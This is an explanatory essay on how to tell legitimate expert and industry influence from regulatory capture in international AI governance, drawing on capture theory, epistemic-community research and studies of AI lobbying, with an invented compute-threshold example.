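# Telling legitimate expert influence from capture in international AI governance

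## Experts, interest groups and the bodies that shape AI rules

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the loose collection of expert assessments, summit declarations, technical standards and laws through which governments try to manage the technology across borders. Most of it is a few years old. The officials who work on it seldom build AI systems, so they look for advice, and companies, academics, charities and campaigners provide it, often without being asked.

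Most people who know advanced AI well get their pay, grants or shares from someone with a stake in the rules. If ministers consult only disinterested people, they will meet very few who have trained a large model. If they consult more widely, they need a way to tell useful advice from attempts to bend the rules. People on every side of AI policy now accuse the others of having "captured" the process, and they often apply the word to any influence they dislike.

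### Why governments need advice from people with a stake

Companies hold most of what a regulator would want to examine. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Industry made 87 of them, and universities working alone made one. The list is hand-picked and not a full census, but the gap is large. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (a rough measure of size), the amount of training data or the training time for several of their largest models. An outsider who wants to check a company's safety claim may need that company's help to do it.

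Waiting for better public evidence is also risky. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Governments therefore decide early, while they are still unsure, and experts matter most at that stage.

Regulators' dependence on outside technical information creates a risk of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make an industry more likely to capture its regulator: rapid innovation, a regulator who knows less than the firms do, and concentrated resources. The AI industry meets all three. Scholars use the term "information capture" when an industry captures its regulator by controlling the technical information the regulator depends on. One worry is that well-funded companies will overwhelm officials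 with technical material that nobody else can match.

There is some evidence against that version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group. But at equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society organisations 2.3 times as many. Any advantage companies have in these exchanges apparently doesn't come from citing more sources. However, a citation count covers only the sources a commenter chose to cite, and the information officials lack most is unpublished. Tran and colleagues also point out that companies reach officials through lobbying, testimony and the press.

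### Expert communities, interest groups and capture

Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on experts in world politics, gave the term "epistemic community" its standard meaning. It is a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs, standards of proof and a policy aim, and whose advice governments seek because of their expertise. An interest group is any organisation that presses for policies that its members or backers value or gain from. In Haas's whaling example, the cetologists, who study whales, formed an epistemic community, and the managers of the whaling companies were an interest group. The environmentalists who lobbied for the whales also count as an interest group under this definition.

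The terms "epistemic community" and "interest group" are both neutral. Experts in an epistemic community also want something from policy, and Haas includes shared values in his definition. He is explicit that these experts can agree and still be wrong. For Haas, the difference is that they would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on.

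Regulatory capture occurs when a special interest steers rules away from the public interest and towards its own. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a case as capture only if the policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. A bad rule that officials write unaided is therefore a different kind of failure, and a good rule that a company successfully lobbies for is not capture either. Wei and colleagues consider only industry, though a foundation or a campaign could in principle steer a rule in the same way.

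The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although the article doesn't use that phrase. Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state has a power to coerce that firms lack, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product (or promote goods that sell alongside it), and fix prices. Stigler thought that firms usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start up since the board was created in 1938.

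Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little, so few take the trouble to study the policy. Stigler estimated that the oil import quotas of his day cost Americans $5 billion a year or more, yet the oil companies had far more reason to study them than any one voter did. An industry with that much at stake can also offer politicians campaign money, jobs and help turning out the vote.

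Stigler tested the theory on the limits that every American state had set on truck size and weight by the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. He found that limits were looser in states where farms had many trucks, and tighter in states where rail journeys were short, because there trucks threatened the railways' business most.

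Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, accept that the article is important but doubt much of its proof. States with long rail journeys may have had fewer people, in which case heavy trucks put fewer of them at risk and a public-spirited legislator would have set the same truck weight limits. Stigler's claim that regulation "as a rule" serves the industry also doesn't fit what came next, when the United States deregulated airlines and trucking and passed environmental laws that industry had fought. They also object that Stigler assumed a conflict between the industry's interest and the public's but never showed it. This objection matters most for AI, because a rule that suits a large AI company may still be a good rule.

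In arguments about AI, most people who allege capture mean Stigler's version, in which big developers support strict licensing because small rivals could not afford it. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that companies would instead secure weak rules or none, so the word now covers two nearly opposite accusations.

### Influence without capture

Lobbying is lawful in most democracies, and officials often want it. A US agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite public comments and consider them before finalizing the rule. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But they also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to public comments, they made no change to the binding text.

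Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because regulators learn from it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most did not think that industry had captured US policy on such models, although many disliked how much influence it had. The interviews are now poor evidence about the present, but the experts were right to distinguish a lot of influence from capture.

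Capture does not require bribes or bad faith, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes. An official may sincerely come to see a problem as the industry sees it, so a clean record on corruption does not rule out capture.

### Where international AI policy takes shape

Two bodies summarise the science. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts within the UN system, publishes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military. It sets no rules and prescribes no policy, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. It grew out of the first AI summit in 2023 and does not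 recommend policies either.

Governments debate what to do with such findings in separate forums. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state and also admits companies, academics and civil society, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets again in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Their predecessors reported that views still differ even on the scope of AI governance. A separate series of AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, produces declarations and voluntary pledges.

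Firmer obligations come from codes of practice, technical standards and laws. Independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, with comments from companies and many others. The code gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Technical standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization and its European counterparts, turn broad legal duties into requirements that an engineer can check, and company staff do much of the drafting. Some laws also have effects abroad. The AI Act covers foreign companies that put their models on the European market, and American rules bind firms whose products much of the world uses.

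Lobbyists can win different things from different bodies. A scientific assessment is not binding, but it affects which dangers diplomats can treat as established and which sound speculative. Technical standards rarely make the news, but a change in their wording may determine how much testing a company has to pay for.

### Who takes part

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have inside knowledge and a great deal of money at stake. Their interests only partly overlap with those of their business customers, because a law can place duties on either the developer of a model or the firm that deploys it, and each has reason to want the other to bear them. Wei and colleagues heard that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and by raising the computing threshold above which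 a model counts as advanced.

Investors and trade groups stand behind the developers. Some investors make accusations of capture, and Wei and colleagues cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one of several corporate voices whose accusations seem to serve their own interests. Trade groups do work that single companies leave undone. In the comments that Tran and colleagues analysed, they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists schools, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the established groups whose income AI may threaten, and any of them might press an AI regulator for protection.

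Philanthropies pay for much of the policy work done outside companies and governments. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a major funder of work on severe AI risks, while foundations such as Ford and MacArthur support work on how AI affects rights and communities.

Safety advocates are people and organisations that press for policy against severe harms from advanced AI, including human extinction. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, is a well-known example. Other researchers concentrate on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance, and on the power of the companies behind it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) comes from this second group. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and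 oversight*, the researchers examined news articles about large international AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, with methods that resemble those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage is good evidence that companies tried to influence policy, but much weaker evidence that they changed the rules.

These two groups do not always see each other as allies. Yew and Judge, cited by Tran and colleagues, find that technical claims about AI safety can shift oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. A safety advocate could reply that a warning may be true regardless of who benefits from it.

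Finally, states receive expert advice while also having industries to promote. The AI Index credits the United States with 50 of the notable models of 2025 and China with 30. Haas observed that officials sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and to spread the blame if it goes wrong. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the resulting tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) as one between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be credible.

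One person can belong to several of these groups. Bengio is a university professor, co-president of LawZero (a non-profit that works on safer AI), chair of the International AI Safety Report and co-chair of the UN panel. A single label such as "academic" is therefore little help in judging an expert's influence. Holding several posts doesn't prove that Bengio is biased, and someone with his knowledge was likely to be given them.

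### The order of the tests

A charge of capture is easier to judge in stages. The accuser first has to state who moved which rule, by what means, and away from what account of the public interest. The second step is to check whether the accused group's conduct supports its claim to be an expert community. Both steps can be tried on the disputes over ozone, climate and arms control, where decades of evidence now show how the experts and the lobbies behaved. For AI, the next step is to trace who funds the experts. It is harder to find out whether the funding changed their advice, since an expert may have held the same view long before receiving a grant. The procedures of the advisory and drafting bodies need a separate check, because participants may be quite self-interested even when the process is sound, or may give honest advice that a poor process wastes. The last question is whether safety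 advocates and industry exert different kinds of influence, or the same kind for different ends.

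## Stating a capture charge so that it can be tested

Someone who says that AI companies have captured a summit or a standards body has usually not said enough for anyone to check. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist and David Moss a professor at Harvard Business School. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009 they came across dozens of claims that industries had captured their regulators, and noticed that the claims fitted the story well but came with little solid evidence. They want an accuser to supply three things:

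1. A public-interest baseline, meaning a stated account of what policy would serve the public, which critics could show to be mistaken.
2. A shift in policy away from that baseline and towards what the special interest wants.
3. Deliberate action by the special interest that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The baseline has to rule something out. "AI policy should benefit humanity" is useless, because almost any rule fits it. "Outsiders should test any model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus" is much better. A critic can object that it is too narrow or costs too much, and anyone can check whether a given rule requires such testing.

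For the third requirement, Carpenter and Moss accept plausible causation, because social scientists can seldom run an experiment on a law. Many charges fail even this test, because policy can go wrong without lobbying. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study rules that set minimum safety investments for companies that build AI models and companies that adapt them. If the government sets the minimums badly, overall safety can fall even when the companies are only following their incentives, because the builder can free-ride on the safety work that the law demands of the adapter.

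Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, a special interest has made a rule worse, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or entirely replaced. They suspect that weak capture is common. Since they define capture as something that happens "consistently or repeatedly", a single bad clause is at most evidence of capture and can't establish it alone.

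### When a rule suits a company

Every regulation leaves somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that a search for the winners is therefore "virtually certain to succeed". This is especially true of AI, where some companies ask for strict rules and others for hardly any. Whatever a government does will probably match what at least one of them wants.

A company may benefit from a rule because it lobbied against the public interest, but it may also benefit by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because the rule is good for nearly everyone. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an American limit on cotton dust in workplaces. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they liked having a barrier against newcomers. He may be right, but American laws are generally hard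 to change, and the public may simply have supported the limit.

Motive isn't enough to prove capture either. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come to see things the railways' way. The letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railways captured their regulator.

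Some scholars define capture without requiring intent. Birhane and colleagues quote the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro, who finds capture wherever agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated firms favour. A long run of such decisions is a good reason to investigate, but under Shapiro's definition an agency would count as captured even if the firms happened to be right. Carpenter and Moss admit that they may miss real cases by insisting on intent, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

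### Money, information and culture

An accuser also has to say how the special interest got its way, because each channel leaves different traces.

Capture charges traditionally point to money and jobs. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists several routes besides bribery. An agency may depend on the firms it regulates for funding, firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, or officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists. The standard AI example is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently brought up O because O had criticized the technology industry in office and then, after joining the French AI company Mistral, lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that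 would have helped the company. This is good evidence of motive and action, but it doesn't establish that the exemption was bad policy or that O's lobbying affected the text.

Wagner (2010), the lawyer who developed the idea of information capture, argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that Congress and the courts never required anyone to filter what goes into the American regulatory process, so a participant gains by sending too much. A shorter version of the article (Wagner, 2011) adds that some legal doctrines meant to keep agencies' decisions in the open unintentionally encourage this. The comment files that Tran and colleagues studied would be one place to look for it. With AI, though, withholding seems to be the bigger problem. Interviewees in nine of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews complained that companies kept back important facts or released only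 flattering ones, while only one interviewee mentioned flooding officials with information. To test a charge of withholding, an investigator would look for a decision that rested on a company's figure that officials had no means of checking.

Cultural capture is harder to state precisely. Kwak, a law professor, thinks officials are more likely to adopt a view if it comes from people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. In one supporting experiment, researchers chose "stars" more or less at random but told participants that the stars had done well in a trivia quiz. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a visit by officials from a new consumer protection agency to a large bank in 2010. A bank executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors, and the employee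 replied, "No, I'm one of you."

These stories are suggestive, but Kwak admits that they can prove little. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak recalls that the hard part was telling cultural capture from ideology, since an official may favour markets simply out of conviction. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. Carpenter and Moss still require an accuser to show that firms set out to shape the climate of opinion for private gain and that the public lost by it. Friendships between officials and executives, or between officials and safety researchers, can help explain a decision already shown to be bad, but they can't prove capture on their own.

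### Weak rules and strict rules

Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms make the text or enforcement of regulation weaker than the public interest requires. They contrast it with the kind Stigler described, in which strict rules keep rivals out, and which they call entry-barrier capture. Most of the alarm in recent decades has been about corrosive capture. Their examples of how regulation can erode include rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised.

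The two kinds of capture need different remedies. Stigler and many later economists concluded that the remedy was deregulation, which makes sense if the rules protect incumbents from competition. If the industry has instead spent years weakening the rules, deregulation gives it more of what it wanted.

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit them for economic or political advantage, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary. *Law Proofing the Future*, which cites Metcalf for its three conditions for capture, describes how large technology firms might do this by offering their internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different systems will struggle to match them. Critics have accused Anthropic, among others, of wanting rules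 for this sort of reason. But the conditions Metcalf identifies don't favour strict rules over weak ones, because firms can talk a regulator who knows less than they do out of a good rule as easily as into a bad one.

### An invented example: from 12 developers to 3

Suppose a government drafts a rule requiring independent safety tests for AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The draft covers twelve developers. A trade association that represents nine of them asks for a higher threshold, and the government agrees. The final rule covers three developers.

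A critic calls this capture. So far the critic's evidence is a narrower rule, some happy companies and a lobbying campaign, which is roughly what most public accusations of capture consist of. The critic still needs a baseline to compare the draft and final rules against. Suppose the baseline is that outsiders should test every model that could seriously help a novice attack a power grid, and no others. Government scientists then examine the models of the nine exempted developers and find that five developers have a model that could give such help. The final rule is further from the baseline than the draft was for those five, but closer for the other four, because testing their models would have cost money without protecting anyone.

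The critic then has to connect the change to the lobbying. It would help if the ministry's files showed that its engineers had defended the lower line until the week of a private meeting, that the new number first appeared in a letter from the association, and that nobody in the ministry ever gave a technical reason for it. An internal memo in which the association discussed the five dangerous models would be stronger evidence. Even then the charge might fail, perhaps because parliament had cut the ministry's budget and the ministry could only afford to supervise three companies.

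In a different version of the case, the scientists find that none of the nine developers has a dangerous model. Academics without ties to the industry had already complained that computing power was a poor guide to danger. The ministry publishes the test results, explains the new line and promises to review it every year. This looks like a sound correction, even though the association lobbied just as hard as in the first version and still got what it wanted.

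In the first version, the critic would have a decent case for weak capture. Testing three developers is probably better than testing none, so it makes more sense to bring the other five back under the rule than to repeal it. The critic should also look at the ministry's next few decisions, because one concession isn't enough to show a pattern.

The opposite accusation is that a large company wants rules that are expensive to follow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that compliance costs every covered developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a firm that takes in $50 billion, and 50% for one that takes in $10 million. The large firm might well support the rule, and the small one might well say it was designed to hurt competitors.

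But a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it, and some tests cost the same regardless of the company's size. The small firm has to show that a cheaper design would have protected the public about as well and that the large firm worked to prevent it. If a $200,000 test would catch the same faults and the large firm's lobbyists had persuaded the ministry to reject it, the charge would be serious.

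Training cost may also be a better comparison than revenue. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that worries about regulatory barriers to entry don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs". An extra $5 million would add 0.5% to a billion-dollar bill, which would hardly deter anyone who could raise the billion. This argument works only if the rule is limited to such models. A rule that also covered small businesses adapting somebody else's model could easily drive them out.

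### Two studies of influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues give an early account of which channels AI companies use. They showed interviewees a list of possible channels, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. The table lists six channels that came up often and two that came up less than one might expect.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
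|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Rely on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsor articles and co-host events | 7 |
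| Donations and gifts | Give money, favours or speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

The most common channel is the arguments companies make to officials. It is also one of the least visible, because arguments don't have to be registered as gifts do. Interviewees described companies warning officials that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China, or keeping the discussion on technical details, where the companies know most.

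The counts show in how many interviews a channel came up, not how well it works. The sample was small and not random, the list may have prompted some answers, and the study covers only companies' influence on American policy. Only three interviewees talked about companies using regulation against competitors. One doubted that AI developers were doing this, since they had yet to turn their products into a successful business, but that reason no longer holds. Another suspected that large companies wanted to write their existing practices into law so that they could avoid new costs while rivals had to catch up.

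Birhane and colleagues tried to be more systematic by looking for each of the 27 mechanisms on their list, which range from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the British, South Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Two members of the team read each article independently. The team found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters reports.

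The two readers often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped on 44, and had nothing in common on 35. They then discussed the disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. This will have corrected simple oversights, but the initial disagreement suggests that another team using the same list might arrive at quite different totals. The choice of articles also affected the totals, since lobbying turned up in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones.

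A count like this doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, and Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether the mechanisms affected any regulation. To show that reported lobbying amounted to capture, someone would have to compare the rule before and after, against a stated baseline, and rule out other causes. Several of the 27 mechanisms, such as breaking copyright law and hyping a product, aren't attempts to change a rule. These may be serious wrongs, but a company can commit them while every regulator remains independent.

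Birhane and colleagues nevertheless urge policymakers to treat the extent of capture as an emergency, but a tally of reported conduct can't support that claim. The study is better used as a list of leads. For example, they found ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry, and in four of them the official kept a stake in a company while in office. Each of those cases could be investigated as a separate charge.

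### Who decides what the public interest is?

The most difficult objection is that people who disagree about what the public needs will also disagree about whether anyone has been captured, however good the evidence on lobbying. Engstrom (2013) points out that the standard definition of capture presupposes a conception of the public interest, and that arguments about capture then depend on a difficult counterfactual. When Wei and colleagues asked interviewees what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals. Interviewees in 15 of the 17 interviews wanted to prevent harm, but beyond that they split between innovation, privacy, community empowerment, legal certainty and other goals.

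Kwak shows how the problem can prevent a judgment about capture even after a disaster. American financial regulators spent years giving banks much of what they wanted, and the 2008 crisis followed. The crisis alone does not prove capture, because a reasonable policy can turn out badly, and at the time there were plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get. Kwak concludes that no one can categorically say financial deregulation as a whole was against the public interest, though some individual decisions are very hard to defend.

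Carpenter and Moss reply that an accuser needs to state and defend a baseline, so that others know what they are disputing, but doesn't need one that everyone accepts. More concretely, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the public interest be taken from laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Capture is then a departure from the intent of those laws. This works well when an agency fails to enforce its own statute, but less well when lobbyists shaped the statute, which Carpenter and Moss agree can happen. International AI policy also has no world legislature to supply a baseline. The AI Act's stated purpose is both to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so lobbyists on either side can quote part of it.

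Testing the charge against several baselines partly solves this problem. In the invented example, suppose the ministry had exempted a developer whose model could help attack a power grid while still requiring paperwork for a harmless one. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about safety could both call that a bad change. If instead the verdict depends entirely on which of them is judging, their disagreement is about values, and calling it capture hides that.

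### Capture by groups that sell nothing

Whether a charity or a campaign can capture policy depends a good deal on how capture is defined. Wei and colleagues and Birhane and colleagues both treat it as something companies do. That is a reasonable limit for their studies, but it isn't evidence that other groups behave better.

Carpenter and Moss also write mostly about industry, but they call "regulated industry" a convenient shorthand. They accept that a labour union could capture a regulation, as could activists who value something like safety or the environment more than the public does. Kwak notes that critics have accused environmental groups of capturing the US Environmental Protection Agency, although other scholars reject the accusation.

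A safety advocate could meet all three requirements. Suppose a foundation-funded campaign persuades a government to ban a class of medical AI models. The ban prevents a very unlikely accident but deprives many patients of treatment, so it does more harm than good on any baseline that gives those patients ordinary weight. If the government would not have acted without the campaign, then the campaign captured the policy, at least on that baseline. The campaigners might dispute the baseline by arguing that the accident would be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the treatments. They are entitled to make that argument, just as a company is entitled to argue that a strict rule would cost more than it saves.

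They might also argue that they are sincere. Carpenter and Moss say in one place that industry must "knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest, which would seem to clear anyone who honestly believes in the cause. But when they list what an accuser has to show, they require only intent to bring about the shift in policy. The second version is more workable, since few people think of themselves as working against the public. Under the first, a chief executive who believes that light regulation is best for everyone would escape the charge as easily as the campaigner.

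## Testing a group's claim to be an expert community

Sincere people can still push a rule the wrong way, so an official deciding whose advice to trust has to look at something other than sincerity. Haas looks at what the members of a group have in common. In an epistemic community, they share:

1. Values, which give them a reason to get involved in policy at all.
2. Causal beliefs, drawn from their own analysis, about what produces a problem and how different policies would affect it.
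3. Standards of validity, meaning agreed criteria for weighing and checking knowledge in their field.
4. A policy aim, to which they apply their professional skills, presumably because they think people will be better off.

In *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, Löblová (2018) finds that European specialists in health technology assessment meet all four criteria. These specialists evaluate treatments so that health services can decide what to pay for. They think public money should go only to treatments that work or are worth their cost. They believe that evidence-based decisions distribute health spending better, and that a treatment's effects can be measured or at least categorised. They want governments to adopt such assessments in response to rising health budgets.

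### Experts, lobbies, professions and agencies

Haas sorts the groups that take part in policy mainly by whether their members share values and whether they share causal beliefs.

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared values** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared values** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and coalitions of officials |

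Members of an interest group share a goal but may disagree about how the world works. Two companies might lobby together against requiring a licence for advanced AI, one because it thinks its models are harmless and the other because it thinks its models are dangerous but its own testing is good enough.

Economists share methods and a good deal of knowledge, but they don't all want the same policies, so on Haas's account the profession as a whole is not an epistemic community. He thinks a subgroup such as the Keynesians could be one, because its members contribute to concrete projects that reflect their shared views. Government agencies, in his view, mostly protect their missions and budgets. An expert who takes a job in an agency can still belong to an epistemic community if they keep pursuing the community's aims there.

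Haas calls the research to identify such a community "straightforward but painstaking". Investigators can look for names that recur on delegation lists and among the drafters of background reports, then read those people's early publications, speeches and testimony to learn what they believed. If the field uses mathematical models, investigators can check whether the key variables and equations agree. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cited Haas's essay, but reports that scholars rarely check for the four features. They more often use "epistemic community" for any group of experts giving advice.

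### What a group does when the evidence changes

Haas's most useful claim is that an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, would withdraw if its causal beliefs proved wrong. Dunlop quotes an earlier version from 1990, in which the experts "would retract their advice or suspend judgement".

Suppose a trade association opposes a safety test because it would delay products by six months, and a trial then shows that the test takes a week. Haas would expect a group of experts to drop the objection, whereas an interest group might say that the real problem was always confidentiality. One such switch proves little, since people can honestly have two reasons for a view. But a group that replaces every refuted reason with a new one and never changes its demand probably didn't base the demand on those reasons.

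A single odd result shouldn't silence a whole field. Haas expects new information to set off intense internal debates that may end in a revised consensus, and experts can reasonably keep advising while they check whether a surprising finding is sound. Nor can anyone apply the test to a group that has never met serious contrary evidence, perhaps because its beliefs are true.

Haas himself gives a reason to doubt the prediction. He writes that members' institutional ties and informal networks give them moral support for unpopular beliefs and inhibit them from recanting later. These ties may therefore stop a community from withdrawing when it should. There are cases on the other side, such as the atmospheric scientists in industry who, according to Haas, stuck to their findings on ozone even though these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs.

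A more serious problem is that Haas lets each community define its own standards of validity, so a community may never fail them. His father, the political scientist Ernst Haas, had wanted such groups to submit their beliefs to outside tests, but the younger Haas doubted that universal tests existed. Dunlop cites Jeremy Youde's research on AIDS policy in South Africa, which describes an epistemic community and a "counter-epistemic community" with a fundamentally different account of the disease. The dissenters had shared beliefs, shared standards and a shared aim, yet they rejected the overwhelming evidence that HIV causes AIDS.

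### Can campaigners be experts?

Haas's definition of an epistemic community includes values and a policy aim among its four features, so a researcher who campaigns has not necessarily stopped being an expert, as people often claim. The test is where the aim came from. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, holds that an epistemic community's goals must derive from its expert knowledge, and that it loses authority with officials if they derive from anything else.

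Outsiders will find this hard to check. Cross reports the scholar Ronald Krebs's worry that experts may be serving their own careers or reflecting their country's culture and strategic interests. Dunlop compares experts to long-term shareholders in the knowledge they create, who may compete to control a field even without a direct financial incentive. She also cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe, which found that their policy preferences varied with their nationality and political leanings. So experts who disagree about policy may partly be disagreeing about values.

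Calling a group an epistemic community isn't a compliment. David Toke accused Haas of giving experts too much influence at the expense of interest groups and social movements, and of implying that experts were superior. Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities: A Reply to Toke* accepted that Haas's approach has trouble with the relations between experts and other groups but rejected the charge of superiority.

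### Cohesion and influence

Haas never limited his concept to natural scientists, but most later research was about scientists, environmentalists and economists. Cross wants to include diplomats, judges, bankers and military officers because, she argues, professionalism holds these communities together and science is only one form of it. She would measure a community's cohesion by how its members are selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, their professional norms and their common culture. She hypothesizes that more cohesive communities have more influence.

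In one of Cross's examples, senior military officials at the European Union often skip a meeting when their capitals have given them firm instructions that go against an existing consensus, and send a deputy to read the instructions out. This is good evidence of cohesion, but cohesion helps a group persuade people whether or not the group is right. A defence minister might also reasonably ask whom these officers are working for, and the social ties that Cross counts as a strength are much like the ones Kwak worried about in describing cultural capture.

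Expertise alone doesn't make a group an epistemic community. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2015) studied two EU bodies staffed by security experts, the European Defence Agency and the Intelligence Analysis Centre, and concluded that neither qualified. She blames rigid hierarchy combined with a limited mandate at the Defence Agency, and professional secrecy at the Intelligence Analysis Centre. Her list of secretive professions includes computing and parts of the corporate world, where people guard their breakthroughs. Secrecy is an obstacle in AI too, because safety staff at a frontier developer may know more about its models than anyone else and be unable to share what they know.

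### Is the label only a prize for winners?

Some critics think scholars identify epistemic communities by starting with policies that experts liked and working backwards. Demortain (2017), in *Experts and the production of international policy knowledge*, argues that experts who influence policy usually hold several roles and move between science, government and business, so they form a loose network at best. In this view, the "community" is either a category that analysts impose or the result of experts' own political efforts to look united. Dunlop objects more mildly that Haas's cases show the most influence experts can have and are a poor guide to what they normally achieve.

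The health specialists' experience shows that a group can be identified as an expert community even if it fails to influence policy. In Poland they ran workshops for officials, gained influence in the health ministry and persuaded the minister to adopt their methods. Löblová reports that a similar community in the Czech Republic pursued the same goal and failed. Demortain's warning still applies to groups that officials assemble themselves. Dunlop describes communities whose members politicians picked to justify a decision already made. The apparent consensus in such a community may reflect only how its members were chosen.

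### How an outsider can choose between experts

Haas's features help to establish what kind of group someone is dealing with. They don't say whom to believe when two groups of experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, considers a novice who has to choose between two rival experts and can't rely on any opinion of their own about the subject. He lists five kinds of evidence such a person might use:

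- the arguments each expert gives, including criticisms of the other;
- agreement from other experts;
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

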